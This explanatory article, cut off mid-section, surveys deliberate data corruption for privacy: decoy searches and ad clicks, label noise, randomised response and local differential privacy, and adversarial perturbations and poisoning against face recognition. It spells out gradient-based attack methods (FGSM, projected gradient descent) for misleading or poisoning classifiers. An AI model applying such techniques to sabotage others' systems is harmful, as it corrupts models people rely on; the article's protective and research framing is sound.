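# Corrupting data on purpose to frustrate machine learning: decoys, noise, adversarial examples and protective poisoning

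## What does it mean to protect people by making data doubtful?

Obfuscation means adding false, ambiguous or misleading information to data so that whoever collects the data learns less from it. People mostly use it when they cannot keep the data to themselves. Some install browser add-ons that send fake searches along with the real ones. Others change the pixels of a photo slightly so that face recognition software fails on it, or publish pictures that spoil the training of an image generator. The idea is much older than machine learning, and privacy scholars and computer scientists worked out many of these methods separately and gave them different names.

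### Radar chaff and the definition of obfuscation

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers flew to Hamburg, and on the way their crews threw out bundles of aluminium-backed paper strips. Each strip was half as long as the German radar's wavelength. Metal of that length resonates and sends the radar's signal back, so the falling strips produced echoes much like those of aircraft. The real bombers still showed on the screens, but the radar crews could no longer pick them out. Britain lost 12 aircraft, according to *Operation Gomorrah is launched* on History.com. The strips had the British code name Window and are now usually called chaff.

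The advantage did not last, because within weeks German engineers were fitting their radars with equipment to tell foil from aircraft. A fast aircraft shifts the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), while drifting foil hardly does. One of the German filters let through only echoes shifted by 200 to 700 hertz. Both air forces had known about the trick before Hamburg. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each had held back for fear that the other would copy it.

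Finn Brunton, a media scholar, and Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, treat chaff as perhaps the purest example of obfuscation. Their 2011 article *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* defines obfuscation as producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse an adversary, or simply to make it slower and costlier to separate good data from bad. The full definition, quoted in Daniel Howe's *Surveillance Countermeasures*, also includes the aim of reducing "the reliability (and value) of data aggregations". In *Obfuscation* (2015), Brunton and Nissenbaum shortened this to the "deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" that interferes with surveillance and data collection. The 2011 wording is more useful here because it covers an altered photo, which is misleading data even though it adds no new record.

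Encryption, deletion and refusal keep data away from the collector. Encryption makes a message unreadable without a key, deletion removes a record, and refusal prevents the record from being created. Obfuscation still gives the collector data but makes it less reliable. This weaker protection can be useful when people can't withhold the data, as with a search engine, which has to read a query to answer it. As Nissenbaum explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, the user has to provide information to get a response and has no say in what happens to it afterwards. Refusal remains possible in theory, but Brunton and Nissenbaum argue in *The Fantasy of Opting Out* that in practice it can leave a person without access to credit and insurance, along with smaller penalties such as higher grocery prices.

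Obfuscation still hands data over, so its protection is less certain than encryption's. A cryptographer can calculate from a key's length and the available computing power how long it would take to guess the key by brute force. Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that obfuscation rarely allows such precision, since its strength depends on what the user wants and what stands in the way. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of their book in the Yale Law Journal, ranks obfuscation as at most a second-best kind of privacy, behind rules and designs that make the processing of personal data safe in the first place. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2019), in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool*, doubted that random noise does much to hide a signal, though he was less dismissive where the opponent is a broad system with a financial motive. His doubt is fair for noise that looks nothing like the signal, but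 chaff matched exactly what the radar was designed to detect.

Brunton and Nissenbaum call obfuscation a weapon of the weak, meaning people who lack legal or political means to resist, but others can use it too. The British used it in their first raid on Hamburg, which killed more than 1,500 civilians. *How to Obfuscate*, an extract from their book published in Nautilus, recounts how thousands of automated Twitter accounts flooded protesters' hashtags with gibberish during the Russian election protests of 2011.

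### How a system learns to recognise a face

Radar chaff worked against a person watching a screen, but most methods of the last two decades have to work against a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a photo to one of several categories.

A modern classifier has many adjustable values, often millions. During training, it receives examples with the correct answers attached. It guesses an answer for each example, a formula measures how wrong the guess was, and a procedure shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the developer freezes the values and puts the classifier to use on new inputs that have no answers attached. Training and use can be months apart and draw on different data.

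To get from pixels to an answer, the classifier computes features, which are properties of the input that help tell the categories apart. Nobody specifies these features in advance. Training selects whichever ones reduce the error, which can include faint patterns that people do not notice. The classifier turns each photo into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An embedding is like a point on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where similar inputs should lie close together.

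Face recognition depends heavily on this map. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against facial recognition, describes the usual arrangement. Developers first train a feature extractor, which turns a face into an embedding, generally on millions of labelled photos, so that pictures of the same person land close together and those of different people land far apart. The company or agency that wants to recognise people then collects named photos, computes their embeddings and stores each one with its name in a reference database. To identify an unknown face, the system computes its embedding and finds the nearest stored one. If the distance is small enough, the system reports the name. Many organisations buy or license the extractor, and they can add a new person to the database without training anything.

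### Where doubt can enter

Suppose a woman posts a portrait on her own website. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections for images, describes what could happen to such a photo. A recognition service may link the face to her identity. A scraper (a program that copies material from websites in bulk) may add the photo to a training set, and a generative model may place her in scenes that never happened. The woman is the protector, the person who alters data to prevent an unwanted inference. The company that runs the recognition service or the model is the operator. The protector normally has no access to the operator's system, and she wants human visitors to still recognise her.

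She could leave the portrait as it is and add decoys, which are false records such as a dozen invented accounts that pair her name with other faces. The operator then has several faces for one name and has to work out which is hers. TrackMeNot, an add-on that Nissenbaum helped develop, applies the same method to web searches.

She could instead alter the portrait so that a trained model misidentifies it. Suppose the operator already has an ordinary photo of her in its database and tries to identify the new portrait, which it found online. A perturbation, which is a small, calculated change to the pixels, can move the portrait's embedding away from that of the stored photo, so that the system finds no match or identifies her as someone else. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. The model doesn't change, so it will match unaltered photos of her as well as before.

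The other possibility is to alter what the operator learns from. If the altered portrait goes into the database under her name, her name is attached to the wrong place on the map, and an ordinary picture taken later by a street camera lands somewhere else. A protective change like this, made before the portrait is published, is called a cloak. The altered portrait may also be used to train an extractor or an image generator, in which case it affects the model's parameters. Altering training data to do this is called data poisoning. One person's photos are a tiny share of the several million used for training, so she has far more influence over her database entry than over the extractor.

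The same file can serve in either of these last two roles, depending on when the operator uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for the difference. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur and includes both evasion, which misleads a model in use, and poisoning.

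The research literature can be confusing because it uses "attack" for both malicious and protective data corruption. Security researchers usually assume an honest company and a hostile outsider. Wenger and colleagues follow this convention and call a person who wants to avoid recognition the "attacker", while Zhang and colleagues call her the "protector" and the company the "adversary". When a paper reports a successful defence against poisoning, it may therefore mean that her protection failed.

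### What counts as success

A protection succeeds when it makes the classifier's answers uninformative, which takes more than making them wrong. Suppose a classifier guesses from a photo whether someone supports a certain party, in a town where half the people do. A perturbation that makes every answer wrong brings its accuracy down to zero, but an operator who notices can reverse the answers and learn who supports the party. The protector would do better to make the classifier right half the time, because its answers would then be no more informative than a coin toss.

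So the better standard is that the data should leave the operator little better informed than before. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this standard precise. It multiplies the old odds by a ratio to get the new odds. The ratio is the probability of seeing this record if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. In the town above, the odds start at one to one. If a certain kind of photo is nine times as common among supporters, seeing one raises the odds to nine to one, or 90 per cent. If the protector can bring the ratio down to one, the operator learns nothing from the photo.

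Decoys fit the same standard. If one real search is hidden among nine equally plausible fakes, any particular search has a one in ten chance of being real. If the operator can discard eight of the fakes, the chance for each remaining search rises to one in two, even though the protector is still sending just as many. Some limits remain no matter how much data is altered. The operator keeps whatever it knew from other sources, and the protection itself can reveal information. In an interview with The Christian Science Monitor, Brunton gives the example of a single masked person in a crowd, who is easier to pick out than anyone would be if nobody wore a mask.

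People who obfuscate data have different goals. Brunton and Nissenbaum list six, from buying time to deniability, and much of the disagreement about whether obfuscation "works" comes from judging one goal by the standard of another. Often the aim is to make the inference more expensive, not to prevent it altogether. Frank Ahearn, a consultant who helps people to disappear, recommends planting false leads, such as a credit check for a flat that the client never rents, so that a pursuer runs out of money. Wenger and colleagues similarly assume that a facial recognition operator processes faces in bulk and has no special interest in any one of them. They expect current tools to fail against an operator who hires a private investigator to find a particular person. Zhang and colleagues go further and want their field to stop promising absolute prevention. When a sufficiently capable operator can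 remove a protection, they count the burden it puts on that operator as one honest measure of its worth.

People also falsify their data as a protest. In 2012 the developer Kevin Ludlow entered hundreds of invented events into his Facebook timeline, including two bouts of cancer and service in many foreign armies. According to Nautilus, he did not expect any person to believe it. He wanted to mislead the site's ad targeting and to object to the way the site drew information out of its users. Publicity helps a protest like this, but a decoy meant to pass as real may be useless once the operator knows about it.

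### Three tests for a protection

Zhang and colleagues formalize protections that do aim to make a system fail. The protector starts with an image $x$ and publishes an altered version $\tilde{x}$, keeping the difference between the two within a small limit, $d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$, so that the image keeps its value for people. The operator then applies some processing $g$ to the published image and feeds the result to a system $F$, hoping to obtain an output $y$, such as the right name. The protection holds if $F(g(\tilde{x})) \ne y$. This condition requires only a wrong output, so it is weaker than the standard of leaving the operator uninformed. The difficulty for the protector, who chooses $\tilde{x}$, is that the operator chooses both $g$ and $F$.

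Zhang and colleagues derive three tests from this: transferability, adaptability and deployment readiness. Transferability is whether a method works on systems that the protector cannot inspect. In the easiest case, called "white-box", the protector has the operator's actual model and can calculate a perturbation against it. In a "gray-box" case, the two sides share some component, such as a publicly available network. In a "black-box" case, the protector has only a surrogate for the hidden model and has to hope that the effect carries over. Security researchers regard white-box access as the severe test because it gives an attacker every advantage, but the black-box case is the severe test for a protector, since someone who posts a photo can rarely look inside the service that will process it. The British were much better placed in 1943, because they had captured parts of a German radar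 the year before and knew which wavelengths to cut their foil for.

Adaptability concerns what a method can withstand. The lowest grade is a trial against a fixed system that does nothing unusual. The next is a trial against routine operations, such as compression and resizing, that any website might perform on an image without knowing about the protection. The highest grade requires a trial against an adaptive operator, who knows the method and tries to defeat it, perhaps by cleaning the image first (purification) or by training the model differently. Zhang and colleagues write that claims of protection fail here more often than anywhere else. This is because the protector cannot revise copies that others have already taken, while the operator has the image and can make as many attempts as it likes. Chaff had to work for only a few minutes, but a portrait may sit in a database for years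 while the operator's tools improve.

Deployment readiness grades the evidence that a protection works in practice. A laboratory demonstration uses models that the researchers run themselves. External validation tests the protection on something they do not control, such as a commercial recognition service or a group of human users. The top grade is sustained operation in the real world. Zhang and colleagues surveyed image protections and found that most had faced only fixed or weakly adaptive opponents, and that there was little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

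## Can fake records or random noise hide the truth?

A fake record hides a true one only if the operator can't tell which is which. Web search is a good test of this because researchers have real search logs to experiment on and anyone can install a program that generates fake searches.

### How TrackMeNot makes up searches

TrackMeNot, the Firefox add-on that Nissenbaum helped develop, sends invented searches to a search engine alongside the user's own. Its first version came out in August 2006, and Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted more than 350,000 downloads. Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, examined its source code to learn how it invents searches.

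The add-on starts with a list of phrases taken from news feeds, which it tops up from a built-in list if there are too few. At intervals that depend on a user setting, it picks a phrase at random. Sometimes it changes the phrase first, for example by keeping only the longest word or by putting it in quotation marks. It then sends the search with the same technical details, such as browser version and operating system, that the user's browser would send. When the results arrive, it sometimes follows one of the links, avoiding advertisements. It also replaces a random entry in its list with a new keyword from the results page.

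The add-on also takes words from the results of the user's real searches, so the list gradually drifts towards subjects that interest the user. A "burst mode" sends several related searches in quick succession, as people do when they rephrase a question.

Even convincing fake searches don't hide the user's network address or cookies from the search engine. If people search for their own name or phone number, that search identifies them no matter what fake searches surround it.

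### What ordinary classifiers could sort out

In 2010 Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could separate the real searches from the fake ones. They couldn't easily ask volunteers to hand over their searches, so they used three months of search logs from about 650,000 people, which AOL had published in 2006. They chose 60 of these people and replayed the last month of each person's searches from a separate browser with TrackMeNot running. The first two months stood in for the history that a search engine would already have had when the person installed the add-on.

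They then trained several standard classifiers from a free software package. The examples of real searches came from each person's two-month history, and the fake ones came from another copy of TrackMeNot, which had produced 42,334 searches in a week. The classifiers used only the words in each search, because adding the time of the search made them less accurate.

Peddinti and Saxena report that, on average, the classifiers identified 48.88 per cent of the real searches and mistook only 0.02 per cent of the fakes for real ones. The first figure is probably a little too high, because two columns in the results seem to have been swapped for ten of the users. The results show almost perfect average scores for those ten, but they mention in the text only six users for whom the classifiers got above 80 per cent. Switching the columns back gives an average of about 44 per cent.

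Even a tiny error rate on fakes can matter, because fakes can vastly outnumber real searches. Suppose TrackMeNot sends 40,000 searches in a month. At an error rate of 0.02 per cent, the classifier will mark eight of them as real. If the user made 100 real searches that month, the classifier will also identify about 49 of those, so most of the searches it marks as real will be real. If the user made only ten, it will mark about five real searches and eight fakes. Peddinti and Saxena conclude that any search the classifier marks as real very probably is real, which seems right for people who search a lot but doubtful for people who rarely do. The classifiers also found a smaller share of light users' real searches, about 12 per cent for those in the lowest group.

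For this attack, the operator needed the user's own search history and a supply of fake searches. Classifiers that the researchers trained on somebody else's history found none of the user's real searches. Any search engine can get the fakes by installing TrackMeNot itself. Any protective software that the public can download has the same problem, because the operator can also run it to produce as many labelled examples as a classifier needs.

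Sending more fake searches didn't help much. Peddinti and Saxena simulated one user at five settings, the fastest sending ten fakes a minute, and one of their classifiers found 56.25 per cent of the real searches at every setting. Broader tests with *OB-WSPES* (Wei, Gu and colleagues, 2021), a system for comparing search obfuscation tools under the same attacks, also led to the conclusion that more fake queries need not give more privacy.

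### The limits of better decoys

Later researchers found still simpler ways to pick out TrackMeNot's searches. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, list attacks based on the searches' meaning, words and even capital letters. They point out that a search engine that kept its logs can also use such an attack on searches from years ago, so a user who relied on the add-on in 2008 may lose that protection much later.

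TrackMeNot's developers have described it as an imperfect, near-term measure for people who want reform. Houssiau and colleagues reject this defence because the add-on's website tells users that it makes accurate profiles much harder to compile. Their objection is fair, because someone who searched for a medical condition and counted on the add-on to hide it could lose a lot.

To see whether a better program could solve this, Houssiau and colleagues analysed an idealised one that sends a block of different searches each time, one of them real. They assumed that the operator knows how the program works and what the user usually searches for. The fakes must be as plausible as the real search, or the operator can filter them out. They should also hide the topic, which ten rewordings of the same question would not do. If the operator later learns the topic from another source, the fakes should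 still hide the exact search.

The last two aims conflict. If a block of twelve equally plausible searches covers twelve topics, the operator has a one in twelve chance of guessing the topic, but once it learns that the user was planning a trip to Sardinia, it knows which search was real. If all twelve are about Sardinia, the operator knows the topic but has only a one in twelve chance of guessing the search. Four topics with three searches each would give it a one in four chance of guessing the topic and, if it already knows the topic, a one in three chance of guessing the search. Houssiau and colleagues proved that any such program faces this kind of trade-off, and in their experiments the achievable protection fell well short of the theoretical limit.

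### Random searches on a live search engine

These results all assume that the operator tries to remove the fakes, but many operators may not. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Firc, Klusáček and Malinka, 2025) examines what happens on Seznam.cz, a Czech search engine that shows account holders the interests it has inferred about them.

One experiment used several accounts with identical personal details, each of which submitted 300 Czech searches about sport, technology and travel over ten days. One account also sent 90 random searches a day, three for every real one, each made of one to three words from Czech, English, French and Spanish dictionaries. Its search results hardly changed, but its list of inferred interests became very different from that of an account without the noise. The list changed more with seven random searches for every real one than with a single random search for every real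 one. Noise that began only after five days could still alter a profile the search engine had already formed.

Noise in Czech alone shifted the profile more than noise in eight languages, although the researchers had expected that more languages might help. This is probably because the engine's profiling concentrates on Czech text, so a Turkish word may have had little effect on the profile.

This result and the finding that extra fakes don't help come from tests that measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. More noise distorts the profile more if the engine counts every search, but the amount may hardly matter if the engine filters the searches first. Firc and colleagues say they assumed an engine that doesn't filter effectively, and they expect that a determined operator could detect fakes using clues such as abrupt changes of language or the absence of clicks.

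Their measurements also show how much the profile changed, which isn't quite the same as how much information the engine lost. Suppose the ordinary account's profile lists three true interests, and the noisy account's profile lists the same three plus nine invented ones. The lists share only a quarter of their combined entries, so they count as very different. An advertiser with the second list has reason to doubt any one entry, but can still reach the right person by showing ads for all twelve interests.

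### Clicking on every advertisement

AdNauseam applies the same idea to advertising. Daniel Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv released this browser add-on in 2014. It hides ads from the user and secretly clicks on them, so ad networks receive signs of interest in everything. The user can set the share of ads it clicks, from none to all.

Howe and Nissenbaum, in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, give two reasons for faking clicks even though a conventional ad blocker would already keep most of these companies from collecting clicks. Fake clicks make the combined data of all users less reliable, which might protect people who don't use the add-on. They are also a form of protest, partly because advertisers often pay for each click. The protest can interfere with protecting others. If the add-on clicks on everything, an ad network can easily recognise it and discard all of that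 user's clicks. The user then avoids being profiled through clicks, but the fake clicks no longer make the combined data less reliable.

With the default settings, the user usually makes no real clicks that a tracker could record, because the only ads shown are on sites that have promised not to track visitors. The fake clicks therefore protect a user's own clicks only if that user chooses to see other ads.

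To avoid malicious software, AdNauseam requests the advertiser's page without running any code that comes back. Some ad networks send a small piece of code that has to run before they count a click, so they never count AdNauseam's clicks. The developers tried opening the ads in hidden, isolated tabs, but as of 2017 they hadn't found a way to do this safely on every system.

Howe and Nissenbaum measured how many outside companies a browser contacted, how long pages took to load and how much memory the browser used. AdNauseam did better on all three than a browser with no blocker or with the popular Adblock Plus, but worse than uBlock Origin, the blocker it is built on. These figures concern safety and speed, and the developers left open whether the clicks changed anyone's advertising profile.

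Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store in January 2017, citing a rule that an add-on should have a single purpose. The developers replied that theirs had one, resisting surveillance by ad networks. The ban shows another weakness of decoys, which is that the operator collecting the data may also control the store that distributes them.

Lee McGuigan, who studies media and journalism, later tested the add-on with Nissenbaum, so the test was only partly independent. They set up their own advertiser and publisher accounts with Google and found that Google charged for most of AdNauseam's clicks. According to InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google's Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy*, they concluded that the company's defences were not sensitive to this kind of clicking. The test showed that Google's billing system accepted most of the clicks as genuine, but not whether they misled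 the system that builds profiles.

Researchers developing a rival to AdNauseam gave automated browsers invented histories in which about one page in ten was an advertising link of the kind AdNauseam visits. They then looked up the profiles compiled by Oracle, at the time a large data broker, and found that about 13 per cent of the interests listed were false. The rival tool, which used a trained model to choose pages likely to mislead the profiler, raised this to 43 per cent. The comparison is rough because the researchers picked ad links at random and didn't run the real AdNauseam, but it suggests that which fakes a program sends matters a good deal more than whether they count as visits.

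### Why random errors average out

A company that trains a classifier usually wants to learn a general rule, such as which purchases suggest that a household has a baby, rather than facts about one user. Random errors interfere much less with learning a general rule.

Suppose 1,000 households with babies fill in a form, and each has a 20 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer. About 800 will still say that they have a baby. A learning program that looks for the most common answer among similar households will learn the right rule without identifying the false forms. Because the errors are random, they contain no other pattern for the program to learn.

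Noise does make the pattern fainter. Let $q$ be the true share of "yes" labels in some group, and suppose that each label is flipped with probability $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta). The share that the operator can expect to see is

$$q' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,q.$$

A difference between two groups therefore shrinks to $1-2\eta$ times its true size. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a gap of 40 percentage points looks like a gap of 20. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the operator needs four times as much data to see the halved gap as clearly. In general, it needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much.

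Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a result of this form in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner chooses from a list of $N$ possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule will have an error rate below $a$ if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2}{a^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

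Flipping labels to spoil a training set does the most damage as the share flipped approaches half. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels raises the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1.6, and flipping 25 per cent by a factor of four. At 40 per cent the factor is 25, and at 49 per cent it is 2,500. The labels become useless only at exactly half. A few people who lie at random have almost no effect on a company with millions of records.

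In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples to the training data for every correctly labelled one. The networks still read more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly.

This is possible because the correct digit still gets slightly more labels than any other. With ten digits, 100 random labels include about ten of each, and the genuine example adds one more for the correct digit, giving it about eleven. This very small lead recurs throughout the training set. The networks did need enough correct examples, and they needed more as the noise increased.

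All of this depends on the errors being random. Someone can do more damage with fewer changes by choosing which labels to falsify or by calculating a perturbation against a particular model.

### Warner's randomised response

Averaging recovers the general pattern but not any one person's answer. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner used this to propose a way of getting honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Each respondent gets a random device, such as a spinner, that points to either "I belong to this group" or "I do not belong to this group". The respondent says only whether the statement is true, and the interviewer can't see which statement it was.

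The effect is the same as telling the truth with a known probability and lying otherwise. Suppose this probability is 0.75, and 10 per cent of people have the trait in question. True "yes" answers from people who have it make up $0.10 \times 0.75 = 0.075$ of all answers, and false ones from people who don't make up $0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, so 30 per cent of people say yes.

The interviewer knows how the spinner works and can undo its effect on the total. With no trait in the population at all, 25 per cent would still say yes, and with everyone having it, 75 per cent would. The true share is therefore

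$$\frac{0.30-0.25}{0.75-0.25}=0.10.$$

The interviewer learns much less about a single respondent who said yes. Of the 30 per cent who gave that answer, only 7.5 percentage points come from people with the trait, so the chance that this person has it is $0.075/0.30$, or 25 per cent. A truthful "yes" would have raised it from 10 per cent to 100. Anyone who says yes can plausibly attribute the answer to the spinner.

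The price is precision. In a survey of 1,000 people who all tell the truth, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point. With the spinner it would be off by about three. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample, the survey needs about nine times as many respondents to be equally precise. (The formula for flipped labels gives a factor of four for a flip rate of 0.25. The rest comes from the answers themselves, which vary more when 30 per cent of people say yes than when 10 per cent do.)

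The increase in sample size is much larger for rarer traits. If only 1 per cent of people have the trait, the same spinner requires about 77 times as many respondents as asking directly. This comparison assumes that people would tell the truth if asked directly, and Warner invented the method because they often wouldn't.

### Local differential privacy

Computer scientists later generalised Warner's idea into what is now usually called local differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one randomised report can reveal about the person who sent it. Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant gave an equivalent definition in 2003. "Local" means that the data is randomised on the person's side, before the collector receives anything. In ordinary differential privacy, a central organisation holds everyone's true data and adds noise only to the statistics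 it releases.

Let $M$ be the randomising procedure, and let $x$ and $x'$ be any two true answers a person might have. The procedure satisfies local differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible reports,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

So no report may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one true answer as under another. In Warner's survey, a person with the trait says yes with probability 0.75 and a person without it with probability 0.25. The ratio is three, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

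The same ratio appears in Bayes' rule, which makes the definition easy to interpret. Before the answer, the odds of having the trait were one to nine. A yes multiplies them by three, giving three to nine, or a probability of 25 per cent. With an $\varepsilon$ of zero, the report would reveal nothing. An $\varepsilon$ of eight allows a ratio of almost 3,000, which is hardly any protection for a single yes-or-no answer, so the phrase "differentially private" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

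### Asking again and again

The protection wears off if the same person answers the same question repeatedly with fresh randomness. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by three, and each "no" divides them by three. After two yeses in a row the interviewer's estimate is 50 per cent, and after four it is 90 per cent.

Real answers would be mixed, but together they can still reveal the trait. A person with the trait who answers 20 times will say yes about 15 times and no about five. The ten extra yeses multiply the odds that the person has the trait by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Software that reports every day could collect that many answers within a few weeks. In terms of the definition, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so the total for $k$ independent answers can reach $k\ln 3$.

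The simplest remedy is to spin once, remember the result and give the same answer every time. The estimate then stays at 25 per cent however often the interviewer asks. Úlfar Erlingsson, Vasyl Pihur and Aleksandra Korolova built a system around this idea and described it in *RAPPOR* (2014). Google used the system in the Chrome browser to gather statistics such as which home pages people had set.

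RAPPOR first turns a piece of text, such as a web address, into a row of ones and zeros. The browser then replaces some of the digits at random and stores this noisy copy. If it replaces each digit with probability one half, and the replacement is equally likely to be a one or a zero, each stored digit is correct with probability 0.75, as in the survey. Whenever Google asks for a report about the same address, the browser starts from the stored copy and adds fresh noise.

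The stored copy provides the lasting protection. An operator who averages thousands of reports can remove the fresh noise, but that reveals only the stored digits, not the true ones. The fresh noise is there to prevent tracking. If the browser sent exactly the same unusual row every time, the operator could use it to recognize and follow the user.

RAPPOR limits the damage from repetition only while the true value stays the same. When a user changes their home page, RAPPOR has to make a new noisy copy, and if the successive values are closely related, the operator can combine the copies to infer them. Age in days is an extreme example, because each day's value follows from the one before.

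### A guarantee against future algorithms

An $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$ will mean the same in 20 years as it does today. The limit concerns the probabilities with which the report is produced, and whatever an algorithm does with the report comes afterwards. If $A$ is any algorithm that works on the report, then for every set $T$ of possible conclusions,

$$\Pr[A(M(x))\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(M(x'))\in T].$$

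This is because each conclusion corresponds to some set of reports, and the original limit already covers every such set. A better classifier may make fuller use of the report, but it can't recover information that the report doesn't contain. The limit holds however much computing power the operator has, even if it knows exactly how the randomising works. TrackMeNot offers no such assurance, since its protection depends on how well today's classifiers can imitate a person's judgement of what looks real.

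The guarantee covers only the report, so the operator may still get the same fact from a pharmacy's records. The survey may also reveal a pattern, for instance that most people in a certain job have the trait, and the operator can apply that pattern to someone who never took part.

Local differential privacy also needs a collector willing to work with noisy reports. Google could accept false home pages from individual users because it wanted to know which pages were common, and it had enough users to make up for the lost precision. Apple uses a similar method to find out which emoji are popular. A search engine, however, has to answer the particular question someone asked. Firc and colleagues mention work by Guglielmo Faggioli and Nicola Ferro that applies differential privacy to the wording of searches, but the more a program changes the wording, the less relevant the results become. A bank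 that wants to check a customer's income would reject a form filled in with the help of a spinner.

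## How can a change that people do not notice mislead a classifier?

Local differential privacy works only if the collector accepts noisy reports. Altering a photo requires no such agreement, because the result looks like any other photo to a person. Classifiers tolerate a lot of random noise, but calculated changes can mislead them at a small fraction of the strength.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested a classifier on altered images of handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got about half of them right. They also picked a wrong label and had a computer search for the smallest change that would produce it. These calculated changes were roughly 16 times weaker than the noise, but they made the classifier fail every time. The same method made AlexNet, a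 leading image classifier of the time, label a series of ordinary photos "ostrich". The researchers called images altered this way adversarial examples.

They also tentatively suggested that such images are extremely rare but lie close to almost every normal image, much as there is a fraction close to every point on a number line. That would explain why these images never appear in ordinary tests.

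### Why tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight and add up the results, with a score above zero meaning "cat" and a score below zero meaning "dog". In this example, the photo has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. The protector may change each pixel by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

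To lower the score, she darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by $0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2. A cat photo with a score of 1 now scores −1, and the classifier labels it a dog.

If she chooses the directions at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, as with the random errors in survey answers, so the score moves by about $100 \times 0.0002 = 0.02$. To move it by 2 with random changes, she would have to change each pixel by about 1, the whole range from black to white.

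More generally, if an image has $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$ and each pixel changes by $\epsilon$, an aimed perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A neural network has no single list of pixel weights, but the gradient provides something similar for any one image. During training, the gradient shows how the error would change if each of the network's adjustable values changed slightly. The same calculation can show how the error would change if each *pixel* changed slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in their fast gradient sign method:

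$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's adjustable values, $J$ the measure of error and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. On handwritten digits, one step with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images. That is a large change for a photo, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost purely black and white.

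The linear explanation isn't quite right for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network behaves less linearly in the direction of the gradient's sign than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's assumption. Small effects can still add up in a nonlinear network, but the best direction may change as the input changes.

### Taking several smaller steps

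Projected gradient descent deals with this by recalculating the direction after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier's robustness. Each step follows the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. The projection, written $\Pi$, returns any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value.

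Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the limit on changes is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel must stay between 112 and 128. After four upward steps it reaches 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection puts it back to 128. If the gradient at the next step points towards a darker pixel, the brightness drops to 126. The program does this for all pixels at once and stops after a set number of steps. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, and it can run again from other starting points and keep the best result.

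Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar errors each time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better, although the result doesn't rule out a rare, stronger perturbation.

The same procedure can produce a particular wrong answer if the program changes the pixels to reduce the error for that answer. It can also hide a face by increasing the distance between the altered portrait's embedding and the original's. Cloaking programs such as Fawkes use embeddings in a related way.

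### Calculating on a surrogate

Calculating the perturbation this way requires the model's gradient, which a protector can't get from a company's hidden model. She has to use a surrogate instead, such as a free face recognition model.

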